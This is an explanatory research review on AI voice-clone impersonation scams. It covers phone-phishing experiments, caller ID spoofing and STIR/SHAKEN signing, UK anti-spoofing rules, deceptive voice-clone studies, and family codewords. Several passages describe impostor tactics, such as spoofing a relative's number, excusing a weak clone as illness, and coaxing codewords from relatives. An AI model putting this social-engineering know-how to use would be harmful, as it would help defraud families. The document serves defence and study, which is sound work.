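| Tax lawsuit, Washington, DC, area code, synthetic male voice | 2 (0.7%) |
| Tax lawsuit, toll-free number | 12 (4.0%) |
| Tax lawsuit, local area code | 6 (2.0%) |
| Tax lawsuit, synthetic female voice | 10 (3.3%) |
| Tax lawsuit, human voice, American accent | 6 (2.0%) |
| Tax lawsuit, human voice, Indian accent | 3 (1.0%) |
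| Unclaimed tax refund | 1 (0.3%) |
| University payroll problem, local area code, no name | 21 (7.0%) |
| University payroll problem, local area code, displayed name | 31 (10.3%) |
| University bonus, local area code, no name | 18 (6.0%) |

The scams may have tricked about 3.7% of the 3,000 people. The rate among people who heard the message must have been much higher, because most calls went to voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 148 (58%) then entered digits.

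Of those 148 people, 35 said the scam had convinced them, 37 said it had not, and 76 did not answer. "Possibly tricked" is a broad measure because it counts all 76 as tricked. If they were like the people who answered, the overall rate would be about 2.4%. But some people may not have wanted to admit that they had just fallen for a scam.

### Did the displayed name matter?

The paper's direct test of a displayed name does not support its abstract's claim that spoofed caller ID significantly increased disclosure of Social Security numbers. The payroll message tricked 31 people when the phone showed the name "W-2 Administration" (a W-2 is the US tax form for wages) and 21 when it showed only a number. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15, or 0.59 after correcting for testing seven hypotheses). The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about one percentage point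 to a rise of about eight in the share of people tricked.

Two differences remained significant after the correction. The university stories without a displayed name tricked 39 of 600 people, while the two IRS stories from a Washington number tricked 3 of 600. A toll-free number also tricked more people than a Washington one, 12 compared with 2. The female voice tricked 10 people and the male voice 2, but this difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The researchers found no significant effect for a human voice, an American accent, or a frightening story rather than a tempting one.

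The calls posing as the university and the IRS differed in area code as well as story, since a caller posing as a local employer would show a local number. The story probably accounted for most of the difference in how many people were tricked. When both calls showed a local area code, 21 people fell for the payroll message and 6 for the IRS lawsuit message. Several people said afterwards that they already knew the IRS would not make such a call.

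The participants' comments show that people don't read caller ID closely. Their desk phones put 91 before the number of every outside caller, and none of the numbers belonged to the university. Yet three people said a university number or name on the screen helped convince them. Another three became suspicious because the number was not the university's. Two trusted the message because it came to their work phone.

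Several interruptions affected the experiment. The journalism school spotted the scam within three hours and later emailed a warning to its staff, the telephone office blocked some calls that were overloading its lines, and complaints halted the experiment for about 12 hours. The computer dialled the numbers in random order, so these problems should have affected all ten groups about equally.

We can learn less about Dana's call from the experiment. The university's telephone department had added an invented office, "W-2 Administration", to the staff directory, so participants saw an official-looking name but not one they knew. A brother's name and photo should be much more persuasive, but the experiment did not test how much more. It also used a recorded message, which can't answer questions, and people may give four digits more readily than all nine. Some participants said they had typed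 in false digits.

Adam Doupé, one of the researchers, advised the public in ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* that "caller ID cannot be trusted". The advice is sound, but it follows from how phone companies pass on numbers, not from the results of the 3,000 calls.

### How US carriers sign calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, has tried to make displayed numbers more reliable by having carriers digitally sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. Congress required carriers to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with extensions for some companies (FCC, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026).

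The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how carriers sign calls. When Dana's brother makes a call, his carrier prepares a data packet containing his number, the carrier's name and a grade for how much the carrier knows about him. It signs the packet with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. Dana's carrier checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the number since his carrier signed it. To sign calls, a carrier needs a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers.

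The grade is called an attestation and has three levels.

| Attestation | What the signing carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A, or full | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that customer's link to the number |
| B, or partial | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C, or gateway | It has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad, or can't meet the conditions for A or B |

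Even a correct A-level attestation only links a customer's account to a number, because the carrier doesn't know who is holding the phone. If a thief steals Dana's brother's phone, the carrier still correctly signs its calls at level A. The same happens if a thief persuades the carrier to move the number to another SIM card, because the carrier's records then link the number to the thief's phone.

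In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers also send a verified caller name whenever they tell the callee's phone that a number is unlikely to be spoofed. This would help Dana if an unfamiliar business called, but it would add little to a call from her brother's number, because a thief using his account would appear under his name.

### Missing and mistaken signatures

Many calls arrive without a signature. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature if it crosses an older network. *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, by the Cloud Communications Alliance, a telecoms industry group, calls this a leading cause of unsigned calls. In 2025 the FCC proposed that companies with older networks upgrade them or adopt another way of authenticating calls within two years.

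TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use its products. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025) reports that only 38.2% of calls arrived with a signature, after a decline that began in October 2024. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the share had risen to 54.8%, the highest the company had seen, and that 33.8% of calls had an A-level attestation. These figures cover calls that the company's customers received from other carriers, so they may not match nationwide traffic.

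In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some carriers send calls over older networks, where the signatures are lost, to hide that they signed them.

Calls from abroad are another gap, because the US company that receives them usually knows nothing about the caller and can give them only a C. ATIS (2025), the industry organisation that oversees the signing system, planned to automate the exchange of signatures between the United States and Canada from about the start of 2026. An impostor can still call from a country that has no such arrangement.

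Mistaken signatures are more dangerous than missing ones because they make a spoofed number look genuine. In 2024, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestations to 3,978 automated calls that used spoofed numbers and played a voice clone of President Joe Biden. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers.

Lingo was not an isolated case. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for carriers, warns that impostors can spoof even highly authenticated calls. In its data for the first half of 2025, which the FCC cites, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%.

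Some of these errors have innocent causes. A business may rent its numbers from one company and make its calls through another, which can't easily confirm that the numbers belong to the business. A carrier may also sell its service through resellers and never learn who the final customer is. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules on what carriers must check before they give an A or a B.

An A is still somewhat useful. In the August 2026 TransNexus figures, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls (automated calls, many of them scams), compared with 7.8% of calls with a C. But the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The figures are also weak evidence about an impostor who phones one family, because his call would not look like part of a mass campaign.

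### What Britain and other countries do

British rules concentrate on blocking or hiding suspicious numbers that arrive from abroad. Under Ofcom guidance in force since January 2025, carriers should block most foreign calls that display a UK landline number, because most callers abroad have no good reason to show one. When BT began blocking such calls on its own network, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month.

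The guidance exempted mobile numbers because British customers who travel need to call home. Ofcom believes some scammers then switched from landline to mobile numbers. Data it requested from the UK mobile networks showed that calls from abroad displaying UK mobile numbers outnumbered those made by the networks' own travelling customers by about six to one, with estimates from individual networks ranging from four to thirteen. Some of the other calls come from legitimate internet services that use mobile numbers, and Ofcom can't separate these from spoofed calls. It still thinks criminals probably spoof UK mobile numbers on at least tens of millions of calls a year, and possibly hundreds of millions.

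From 15 July 2027, Ofcom expects carriers to withhold the number on any call from abroad that shows a UK mobile number they can't verify. A traveller's call over a 4G or 5G network normally passes through the home carrier, which checks the number. Calls over older 2G and 3G networks may take a route where nobody can check it. If Dana lived in Britain, she might therefore see "number withheld" on a genuine call from her brother abroad. But an impostor abroad could no longer make her brother's mobile number appear on her screen. The measure does not cover impostors who call from inside Britain or use an app such as WhatsApp.

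Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia use a more direct check. When a call arrives from abroad showing a domestic mobile number, the receiving network asks the operator that owns the number whether that customer is abroad. This exposes an impostor who spoofs the number of someone in the country, but presumably not one who spoofs the number of someone travelling. Ofcom notes that Britain lacks the shared standards and trusted central service that such checks would need.

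### The number on Dana's screen

Dana lives in the United States, where an impostor may still be able to make her brother's number appear on her phone. Seeing that number would let her rule out a stranger who dials at random and doesn't know whom to imitate. It is much weaker evidence against an impostor who has cloned her brother's voice, because he would probably try to spoof the number too.

How much the right number should reassure Dana depends on two rates that nobody seems to have measured. If her brother calls from his own phone 95% of the time and a well-prepared impostor manages to show that number 80% of the time, her brother is only 1.2 times as likely as the impostor to show the right number (0.95 / 0.80). The impostor is four times as likely as her brother to show an unfamiliar one (0.20 / 0.05). If Dana initially thought there was a 1% chance that the caller was an impostor,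 the right number would lower that to about 0.8%, and an unfamiliar one would raise it to about 4%. On these assumptions, she learns more from an unfamiliar number than from the right one, although even then the caller is probably her brother on a borrowed phone.

The signing system may help Dana's carrier block the call or label it as suspicious, but it gives Dana little help in judging the call herself. Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, so a missing signature is no reason to doubt that the caller is her brother. If her phone shows a tick or the word "verified", a carrier has vouched for the number, but that carrier may have been careless. The packet includes the name of the carrier that signed the call, and a signature from a company her brother has never used would be a useful clue, but phones don't normally display that name.

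Spoofing changes only the caller ID shown on an incoming call, so calling a relative back on their saved number would still reach them unless a thief has taken their phone or number.

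## Voice, number and setting together: the live experiments

When Dana answers the phone, her brother's name, his voice and his reason for calling reach her almost together, and she takes them as one piece of evidence. Researchers mostly test these cues separately. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study of how people judge synthetic speech, notes that listening tests usually leave out the other cues people have in ordinary conversation, and that inattentive listeners detect synthetic speech at close to chance. In two experiments closer to a real call, people heard a cloned voice make a request and had to decide on the spot what to do.

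### Seven pairs and a trusted number

*You Creep! It Really Worked!*, presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop in August 2025, reports an experiment that closely resembled Dana's call. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers concluded that the combination was highly persuasive in getting callees to do what the scammer asked.

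They reached this conclusion by thematic analysis, which means looking for ideas that recur in what participants report. The method can show what such a call is like, but it is poor for measuring how often one works. Seven calls are also too few to give a precise rate, since even seven successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 59%.

Both members of the pairs thought the scam would work best as a family emergency. Their examples of children held for ransom, grandchildren under arrest and relatives in car accidents match cases in the news. This is their opinion, and the news has probably shaped it, since emergencies are the cases that get reported. The only defence participants thought they could use straight away was a codeword that a scammer couldn't guess.

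The experiment can't show whether the familiar voice or the trusted number persuaded people, because the two came together. If it was mainly the number, rules like Ofcom's, which will hide unverified mobile numbers on calls from abroad, would weaken the scam a good deal. If it was mainly the voice, the impostor could ring from any phone and say he had borrowed it. The 3,000 calls in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* can't separate the two effects, because they used neither a familiar voice nor a familiar number.

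Interviews with victims also suggest that people rely on the voice and the setting together. For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people who said that fraudsters had used deepfakes on them. Most had thought of deepfakes as entertainment. During the scam they relied on familiar voices and the social context and didn't check whether the caller was genuine. They believed impersonations more readily when the person imitated was someone they knew moderately well. That may be because people can recognise a moderate acquaintance's voice but can't hear what is wrong with a copy. If so, a cousin or a colleague would be a better choice for an impostor than Dana's brother. But seven people can only suggest such a pattern, and nobody verified that the voices were synthetic.

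### A job interview with a clone in it

The other experiment took place over Zoom, with no phone call or displayed number. Wenger and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students from their own computer science department, 12 men and 2 women, for what they described as a study of speech-recognition systems and privacy. Each student signed a consent form, joined a call of about ten minutes and received a $10 gift card. Two of the researchers conducted the interviews. One spoke normally, while the other stayed silent and played clips from a tablet held close to the computer's microphone. The clips were a clone of the silent researcher's voice, made from less than five minutes of recordings.

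At the start, the real interviewer explained that everybody would keep their cameras off to protect the student's privacy. This also stopped the student from seeing that the second interviewer's lips weren't moving. The real interviewer asked five of the eight questions, and the clone asked three:

- How often do you use speech-recognition systems?
- Can you visit the website in the link I've put in the chat?
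- Can you type your student ID number in the chat, so that we can track your participation?

All 14 answered, opened the website and gave the number, and none showed any hesitation.

The researchers knew the clone was poor, because the same software had done badly in their survey. So in ten of the interviews, the real interviewer mentioned that the other interviewer was unwell and would speak only now and then. In the remaining four, nobody mentioned an illness.

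After each interview, the researchers explained the trick and asked the student about it. Four students were astonished. One said "I really thought it was you like 100%", and another, after a moment's silence, said that computers had just won the Turing test. Seven said the interviewer's apparent illness had removed any doubts they had. One of them found it "really kind of worrying" how sick the interviewer sounded, so the clone's flaws had made that student sympathetic.

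According to Wenger and colleagues, only four students said that something had seemed off, and these were the four who had not heard the excuse about an illness. The individual quotations don't quite match this. The researchers list participants 9, 12, 13 and 14 as the suspicious ones, but participant 11, who had not heard the excuse either, called it "very obviously a fake voice", and participant 8 thought it seemed "pretty weird". That makes six students who noticed something. On the most natural reading, they were all four who hadn't heard the excuse and two of the ten who had. If the excuse made no difference, all four would be among the six by chance only about 15 times in 1,000 (15/1,001), so the excuse probably did help the deception.

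Most of the students who were given no excuse for how the voice sounded came up with their own. Participants 12 and 13 thought the speaker had a cold, and participant 14 blamed a bad microphone.

### Why nobody said anything

These explanations were sensible, because colds and bad microphones are much more common than clones. Suppose again that Dana starts with a 1% chance that her caller is an impostor with a clone, and that a clone sounds odd to her half the time, while her brother sounds odd in one call out of 20. If the voice does sound odd, the chance of an impostor rises from 1% to about 9% (0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495)). The figures are invented, but with any similar ones the caller is still probably her brother. She would have to treat a 9% chance as a reason to stop, and people don't usually do that on the phone to their family.

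Asking the interviewer about the voice also seemed rude. Participant 12, when asked why they had not mentioned its quality, replied, "well that would be quite the insult!" By the figures above, someone who accused every odd-sounding relative of being a machine would make ten false accusations for each correct one.

Politeness may matter less between siblings. Dana can tell her brother that he sounds awful, which a student would be unlikely to say to a researcher. But her remark doesn't test his identity, because it gives an impostor an opening to say he has a cold.

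Several students said they trusted the interview because of where the invitation came from, an email list and a Slack workspace that only department members could use. Participant 9 doubted the voice but still took part fully because the study "seemed like a legit source". In Dana's call, her brother's name on the screen has a similar effect. She has a reason to trust the caller before he speaks, and anything suspicious she hears afterwards has to overcome that trust. The students were right about their mailing list, but an impostor may have faked the number.

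Participants also credited the other interviewer, whose "obviously human presence" was a big factor for participant 9. This interviewer treated the clone as a colleague, so doubting the clone would have meant doubting both of them. Participant 8 said, "since I trust you both, I just went [with] it". Because the real interviewer ran the conversation, the clone said very little and never had to answer an unexpected question.

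Fake kidnappings also use a second speaker. In Del Mastro's call, a man did most of the talking, and the voice she took for her daughter's only cried and apologised. This hides a weak clone in much the same way, but the man frightened her and gave her no reason to trust him. Dana's caller is alone. He could have a supposed clerk who needs the form vouch for him, but Dana wouldn't know the clerk's voice either, so the clerk would add much less than the second interviewer did.

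People who don't voice their suspicion can still protect themselves by making an excuse and giving nothing away. But all of the suspicious students typed their ID numbers, probably because the request seemed harmless and fitted the occasion. Participant 6 explained that the information wasn't very sensitive. The researchers' ethics board had allowed them to ask for nothing more personal than a student ID, which gives access to university services.

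Participant 5 went further and said they would have given out their bank account details, but nobody had asked for them, so the claim is untested. Nearly all the students in Harris and colleagues' study refused to give strangers a Social Security number. A trusted voice might have changed that, but the interview can't show by how much.

### What 14 out of 14 can tell us

A score of 14 out of 14 is consistent with a range of true success rates. The usual lower limit is the rate at which 14 successes out of 14 would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving p¹⁴ = 0.025 gives p = 0.77, so the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 100%. This interval applies to people like these students, given mild requests by researchers from their own department on a call they had agreed to join. The same calculation for the study's smaller groups shows that it provides little evidence about voices the listener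 knows well.

| Students | Number who complied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 of 14 | 77% to 100% |
| Knew the cloned voice at least slightly | 7 of 7 | 59% to 100% |
| Heard nothing about an illness | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Knew the cloned voice "very" or "extremely" well | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |

Dana's case is like that of the two students in the last row, and two students are too few to tell whether the true rate is one in five or nearly everybody.

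Seven of the students knew neither interviewer's voice, and they behaved just like the others. Wenger and colleagues take this as a sign that the trusted setting and the presence of a real person matter more than familiarity with the voice. They may be right, but every student complied, so the data can't show which factors affected compliance. Familiarity might have mattered a great deal with a request that half the students refused.

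The researchers' conclusion that the fake voice consistently fooled people is also too strong. Participant 11 recognised the voice as fake but kept quiet to avoid spoiling the experiment, having had earlier experience with studies that used deception. Someone receiving a real scam call would not have that reason to play along. If participant 11 is the only exception, the voice fooled 13 of 14 people, with an interval from about 66% to almost 100%. Others may also have realised without admitting it. The researchers revealed the trick before asking about it, so some participants may instead have exaggerated their doubts.

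The experiment also had no impostor. The voice belonged to a researcher who was on the call and wanted the ID number, so the students who trusted it were right about who was asking. The interview therefore tests whether people notice or object to synthetic speech from a genuine person, not whether they would accept a stranger claiming to be that person. The students might have let an odd voice pass because everything else about the speaker was right.

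Wenger and colleagues expected computer science graduate students, some of whom did research on security or machine learning, to be among the hardest people to fool. This makes the result more striking, but the group was narrow, since all were between 20 and 35 and most were men. In the researchers' survey, younger people were better than older ones at telling real speakers from fake, and women were better than men, so grandmothers might do better or worse than these students.

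Newer clones are much better than the one in the interview, so an impostor today would need to claim illness less often. The more lasting result is probably that the students tolerated a poor clone, which shows that one can get through a short conversation if the setting is convincing enough.

### A familiar clone against an unfamiliar one

Neither experiment had a comparison group that heard a clone of a stranger's voice. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, though with an animated character on a screen instead of a caller. They asked whether a character that speaks in a familiar voice also takes on the personality of the voice's owner.

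Participants first rated a real person from memory. In one study, 17 students rated their lecturer. In the other, 65 members of online communities rated a social media creator they followed, after proving that they knew the creator's real name and stage name. Everybody then saw the same character say the same words in two cloned voices, that of the person they had rated and that of a stranger, in random order. For each trait, the researchers measured how far the character's rating was from the real person's.

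The familiar voice made little difference. Among the 17 students, it brought ratings closer for likability (an average distance of 1.96 instead of 2.56 on a seven-point scale) and agreeableness. Neither effect appeared in the larger study, where only extraversion ratings came closer, by 0.17 of a point on a five-point scale. That study tested eight outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, so if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive was about a third. Trust, one of the eight, showed no significant effect.

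This is a small reason not to assume that people trust a familiar voice in every setting. It is less relevant to Dana's call, because the participants could see that the character wasn't their lecturer, and nobody claimed that it was. On the phone, the caller does claim to be the person whose voice the listener recognises, and there is no face to contradict the claim. Kuch and colleagues cite earlier work in which familiar voices stayed persuasive in emotional situations despite technical flaws, when listeners had only the sound to go on. They suggest that seeing a body that doesn't fit the voice draws attention to the mismatch.

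In the comments from the larger study, five people described the clone of a stranger's voice as fairly natural or pleasant, and only one said this of the clone of a voice they knew. Several recognised the familiar voice and then listed how the clone differed from the original. So people may judge a clone more critically when they know the voice. In the interview, however, at least some of the students who noticed something wrong had explained it away before it affected what they did.

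### An experiment that would separate the cues

To find out what the voice and the number each contribute, researchers would have to vary them separately and keep everything else the same. They could again recruit pairs of relatives, randomly choose the combination of voice and number for each call, and have the caller always claim to be the relative. Each callee can get only one call, because she will be suspicious once she knows what the study is about.

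| Voice | From the relative's own number | From an unfamiliar number |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the relative | Dana's call | An impostor who says he has borrowed a phone |
| Clone of a stranger of the same sex and similar age | The number without the voice | The old grandparent scam |
| The relative in person, with the same script | An ordinary call | A real call from a borrowed phone |

Comparing the two clones in the left-hand column would show how much the familiar voice adds when the number is right. The same comparison in the right-hand column would show whether the familiar voice makes up for a wrong number. The researchers could make the stranger's clone from a voice in another pair, using the same software so that both clones had the same quality. If people accepted the stranger's clone almost as often as the familiar one, this would support McAfee's argument that an impostor doesn't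 need a close copy.

The bottom row shows how often callees turn away the real person. If Dana refuses to read her Social Security number to anyone on the phone, she is safe from the clone, but her brother has to wait for his form. A callee who refuses only the clone is using the voice as proof. Researchers couldn't distinguish these two kinds of callee without including a real relative in the experiment.

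Such a study would have to be far larger than those with seven pairs or 14 students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% compliance, it would need about 80 callees per side: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78. In the four groups that hear a clone, every call provides evidence about both the voice and the number, so 160 pairs would be enough to estimate both effects. Testing whether the voice and the number reinforce each other would take about four times as many pairs for an effect of the same size. Calls made by the real relatives would require additional pairs.

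A human caller using live voice conversion could answer unexpected questions, unlike the clips in the Zoom interview. The relative could lend the researchers a phone for the afternoon, so the right number would appear without spoofing. After the call, the researchers should ask the callee what she thought of it before telling her it was fake. They should also count separately the callees who refuse, those who put the caller off, and those who hang up and ring back.

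The hardest part of designing these experiments is choosing a request that is serious but safe to make. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* calls it "ethically untenable" to extract real people's data, so its participants guarded invented secrets, which are a poor substitute for real ones. One way round this would be to ask for the participant's real Social Security number and have the caller interrupt as soon as the participant starts to read it out. The researchers would then record that the participant was willing, without learning the number.

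Callees also can't give full consent beforehand without learning what to expect. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), a study of spoken scam warnings, researchers dealt with this by cold-calling participants a day before an appointment they had made for the study, then explaining the deception and asking for permission to keep the data. Studying pairs of relatives is harder, because the person imitated has to agree to the cloning in advance and keep it from the callee. Some callees may be angry with their relative as well as with the researchers.

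Dana's call, in which a brother is filling in a form, is one of the easier versions to stage because it would upset people much less than a call from a sobbing daughter. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers tell a mother that somebody has kidnapped her child. Evidence on emergency calls will probably keep coming from surveys that use strangers' voices, such as the one by Heiding and colleagues, and from the accounts of people who received real scam calls.

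## Codewords and personal questions

A voice clone copies a person's voice but not their knowledge, so better software doesn't help an impostor learn a codeword that two relatives agreed on in person. The impostor has to guess it, find it written down, or persuade someone to reveal it. A secret therefore protects better when fewer other people could know it.

### Facts, memories and agreed words

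Many institutions verify people's identities by asking for facts such as a mother's maiden name or a first pet, which engineers call knowledge-based authentication. Oommen and Sharma describe it as weak because the answers often appear in public records. An obituary for Dana's grandmother might list Dana's mother's maiden name, the grandchildren and the town where they grew up.

People also give the answers away themselves. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,696 US adults for *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026). About half said they take online quizzes or surveys, or download free apps, on social media. AARP warns that quiz answers may match the answers to people's security questions. Thirteen percent said they accept friend requests from people they don't know, so an impostor may also see posts meant only for friends.

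Dana could instead ask about a shared memory that never went online, such as what her brother broke on a childhood holiday. This takes no preparation, and she can ask a different question each time, so an answer overheard on one call won't help a scammer on the next. But cousins and former partners may know the story, and her brother may have forgotten it. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes its editors' attempts to set up codewords. One family drew up possible test questions from memories and in-jokes, but some relatives couldn't answer them.

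The wording matters too. If Dana asks "Do you remember breaking the blue vase?", an impostor only has to say yes.

A question can also work because the caller is badly prepared. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. One woman had received a call from a man who claimed to be her grandson. She told him that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. He had no particular grandson in mind, but an impostor who had cloned a grandson's voice would know which name to give.

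People have to agree on a codeword before the call, but it need not have any connection with the family, so researching the family doesn't help an impostor. Dana and her brother could even disguise it as an ordinary question by agreeing on a false answer. If they agree to say that their first dog was called Portugal, an impostor who has looked up the dog's real name will give the wrong answer. One of Oommen and Sharma's interviewees protects her accounts this way, by memorising invented answers to security questions. The researchers point out that people who forget their invented answers can lock themselves out.

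### How hard a codeword is to guess

Suppose Dana and her brother draw two words at random from a list of 2,048. There are 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 possible pairs, so each guess has about a one in 4.2 million chance of being right. They could choose each word by tossing a coin eleven times, which has 2,048 possible outcomes.

Two random words are more than a single phone call needs. A caller gets perhaps three guesses before Dana hangs up, whereas software attacking a stolen password file can try billions. If the codeword were one word picked at random from a list of 2,048, he would guess it in only about one call in 680 (3 / 2,048). A second word is easy to remember and protects against a scammer who tries many families.

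These figures hold only for randomly chosen words, because words that people choose themselves are easier to predict. If the codeword is the dog's name and the dog appears in public posts, the impostor may need only one guess. If he knows only that there is a dog, and one dog in a hundred is called Luna (an invented figure), guessing "Luna" would work about 40,000 times as often as guessing a codeword made of two random words.

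The word should also be one a caller won't say by accident. When an editor at Scientific American suggested codewords to her partner, he responded to each by describing a situation in which hostage-takers might say it without knowing its meaning.

The right codeword is much stronger evidence than a familiar voice. Suppose Dana's brother remembers the word on 80% of calls, and a well-prepared impostor has obtained it 1% of the time. These figures are also invented, but they would make her brother 80 times as likely as the impostor to give the right word. Recognising his voice favoured him over a clone by a factor of only 1.2. If Dana initially thought there was a 1% chance that the caller was an impostor, hearing the right word would reduce it to about 0.01%.

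A wrong answer changes much less. On the same figures, it raises the chance that the caller is an impostor from 1% to about 5%, because brothers who forget codewords are still far more common than thieves with cloned voices. That is a good reason for Dana to withhold her Social Security number until she has reached her brother another way, but not to conclude that the caller is a criminal.

### Who recommends codewords and who has one

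The first tip in the FBI's public warning *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) is to agree on a secret word or phrase with your family. The ABA Foundation, an affiliate of the American Bankers Association, gives the same advice in its infographic *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025). So do data experts at Australia's national science agency, according to Cosmos' *You need a safe word CSIRO data experts say*. In an AARP bulletin, a fraud specialist at the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions urges every family to have a codeword, and urges anyone who doesn't hear it to hang up and call the relative. The pairs in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* also favoured codewords.

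Few families seem to have agreed on a codeword. Commonwealth Bank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) reports the bank's September 2025 survey of 1,988 Australians. Although 74% agreed that they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, only 20% said they had, and 67% had never discussed AI scams with relatives or friends.

Even the 20% probably overstates the protection, because it counts anyone who has agreed a word with just one person. Dana might share a word with her husband but not her brother, so it wouldn't help her check a call that claims to be from her brother.

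Many of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants had already created codewords with their families. Focus groups at a single facility can't show how common this is among older people, particularly since those who attended may have been more interested in scams than their neighbours.

In a 2026 study by Oommen and Sharma, a woman in her late fifties or early sixties with only some light perception said that older people she knew had received fake family emergency calls, apparently in AI-generated voices. One neighbour lost $15,000. Her family then agreed on codewords, without guidance from any institution, so that they could recognise a genuine distress call.

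This protection may matter more to blind people. Several told the researchers that they relied on the phone to deal with the Social Security Administration because its website and kiosks were hard to use. Another interviewee had listened to AI copies of voices and couldn't tell them from real ones.

A codeword doesn't show that the caller is human, although Oommen and Sharma call the family's codewords an "informal humanness verification protocol". An automated caller passes if its operator has got hold of the word, while a human stranger who doesn't know it fails.

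### How the secret gets lost

A family may not need its codeword for years, so people forget it. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote one of the listening studies, has a codeword with his wife and told Scientific American that couples should ask each other for it every once in a while. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes a security executive who rehearsed one with his daughters. Rehearsal should help, though people may still forget the word in an emergency such as a car crash.

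Writing the codeword down guards against forgetting it, but the written copy can be stolen. The British bank Starling, on its *Safe Phrases* campaign page, advises people to agree on the phrase in person, write it on paper if they must, and never save it on a device. A Scientific American editor suggested a question and answer to her family, but a relative immediately posted the answer in a group text, so they had to find another. A group chat leaves a copy on every member's phone, where anyone who gets into one account can search for it.

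An impostor can also ask for the word. He could call Dana's brother in their mother's voice and claim to have forgotten it, and her brother might tell him. If the whole family shares one codeword, a single deceived relative can give it away for everyone. A separate word for each pair would limit the damage, but a family of five would need ten words, and each person would have to remember four. A shared word also proves only that the caller belongs to the group, so it would not help Dana if the impostor were a cousin or her brother's former wife.

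The person called may also skip the check because the caller sounds desperate. In written testimony quoted by Scientific American, Jennifer DeStefano said people have "more than likely, never" stopped a despairing relative to validate their identity. LBC's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* reports on a survey, publicised by Starling Bank, in which Mortar Research asked more than 3,000 people in Britain about such a call in August 2024. One in 12 said they would send whatever money the caller requested even if the call seemed strange.

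A codeword is harder to use in a fake kidnapping because the supposed kidnapper controls the phone. If a mother asks her daughter for the word, he can say that the daughter isn't allowed to speak. A real kidnapper might also refuse, so his refusal doesn't prove the call is a fraud. The mother is left with the voice she heard and whatever she can find out by contacting her daughter separately.

### Who should ask, and when to change the word

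The person who receives the request should ask for the codeword and let the caller say it. If Dana asks "Is it 'copper kettle'?", she has told the caller the answer. She should also refuse to give hints, because a request for one could come from an impostor or from a brother who has half forgotten the phrase.

An impostor may tell Dana to prove who she is before he goes on. She didn't place the call or ask for anything, so she has no reason to say the codeword. If her brother does need proof that he has reached her, each of them needs a separate secret.

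One of the Scientific American editors and his brother verify each other on calls with an authenticator app, which generates login codes that change frequently. Both loaded the same secret into the app, so their phones show the same six digits. One brother asks for the code, the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. A caller without the secret has one chance in 1,000 of guessing the first half, and any digits he overhears soon expire. He could still defeat the check by phoning both brothers at once, each in the other's voice, and passing the digits between them, but he would need two voice clones and would have to relay the digits quickly.

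*CallShield* (2026) proposes having the phones do a similar exchange automatically, through the sound of the call itself. The callee's side sends a new challenge on every call, and only a caller with the right secret key can answer it. A perfect voice clone doesn't help, and a recording of an earlier answer fails because the challenge has changed. But both people would need the system, and a thief holding someone's unlocked phone might also have the key.

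A spoken codeword lacks this protection. Starling advises changing the phrase occasionally, and immediately if someone else may have learned it. Dana would be safer changing it after every serious use. A caller who gives the right word may have stolen it and could use it again. Even if the caller was her brother, someone on his train may have overheard it.

They should agree on the new word in person, because if Dana chose it during the call, a thief who knew the old word would learn the new one too. They could also draw ten phrases at once, each keep a list on paper, and cross out each phrase after using it. They wouldn't have to memorize the phrases, but the list may be at home when one of them needs it.

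### Whether people would remember to ask

Farid likes codewords because they are simple and, if callers have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask", hard to get around. Experiments that test this are hard to find, such as one where families agree on a codeword and get a staged call with a cloned voice months later. The FBI's warning cites no test of its first tip. For now, the advice rests on reasoning about what an impostor can know, which is little evidence of how people behave when a relative seems to be crying.

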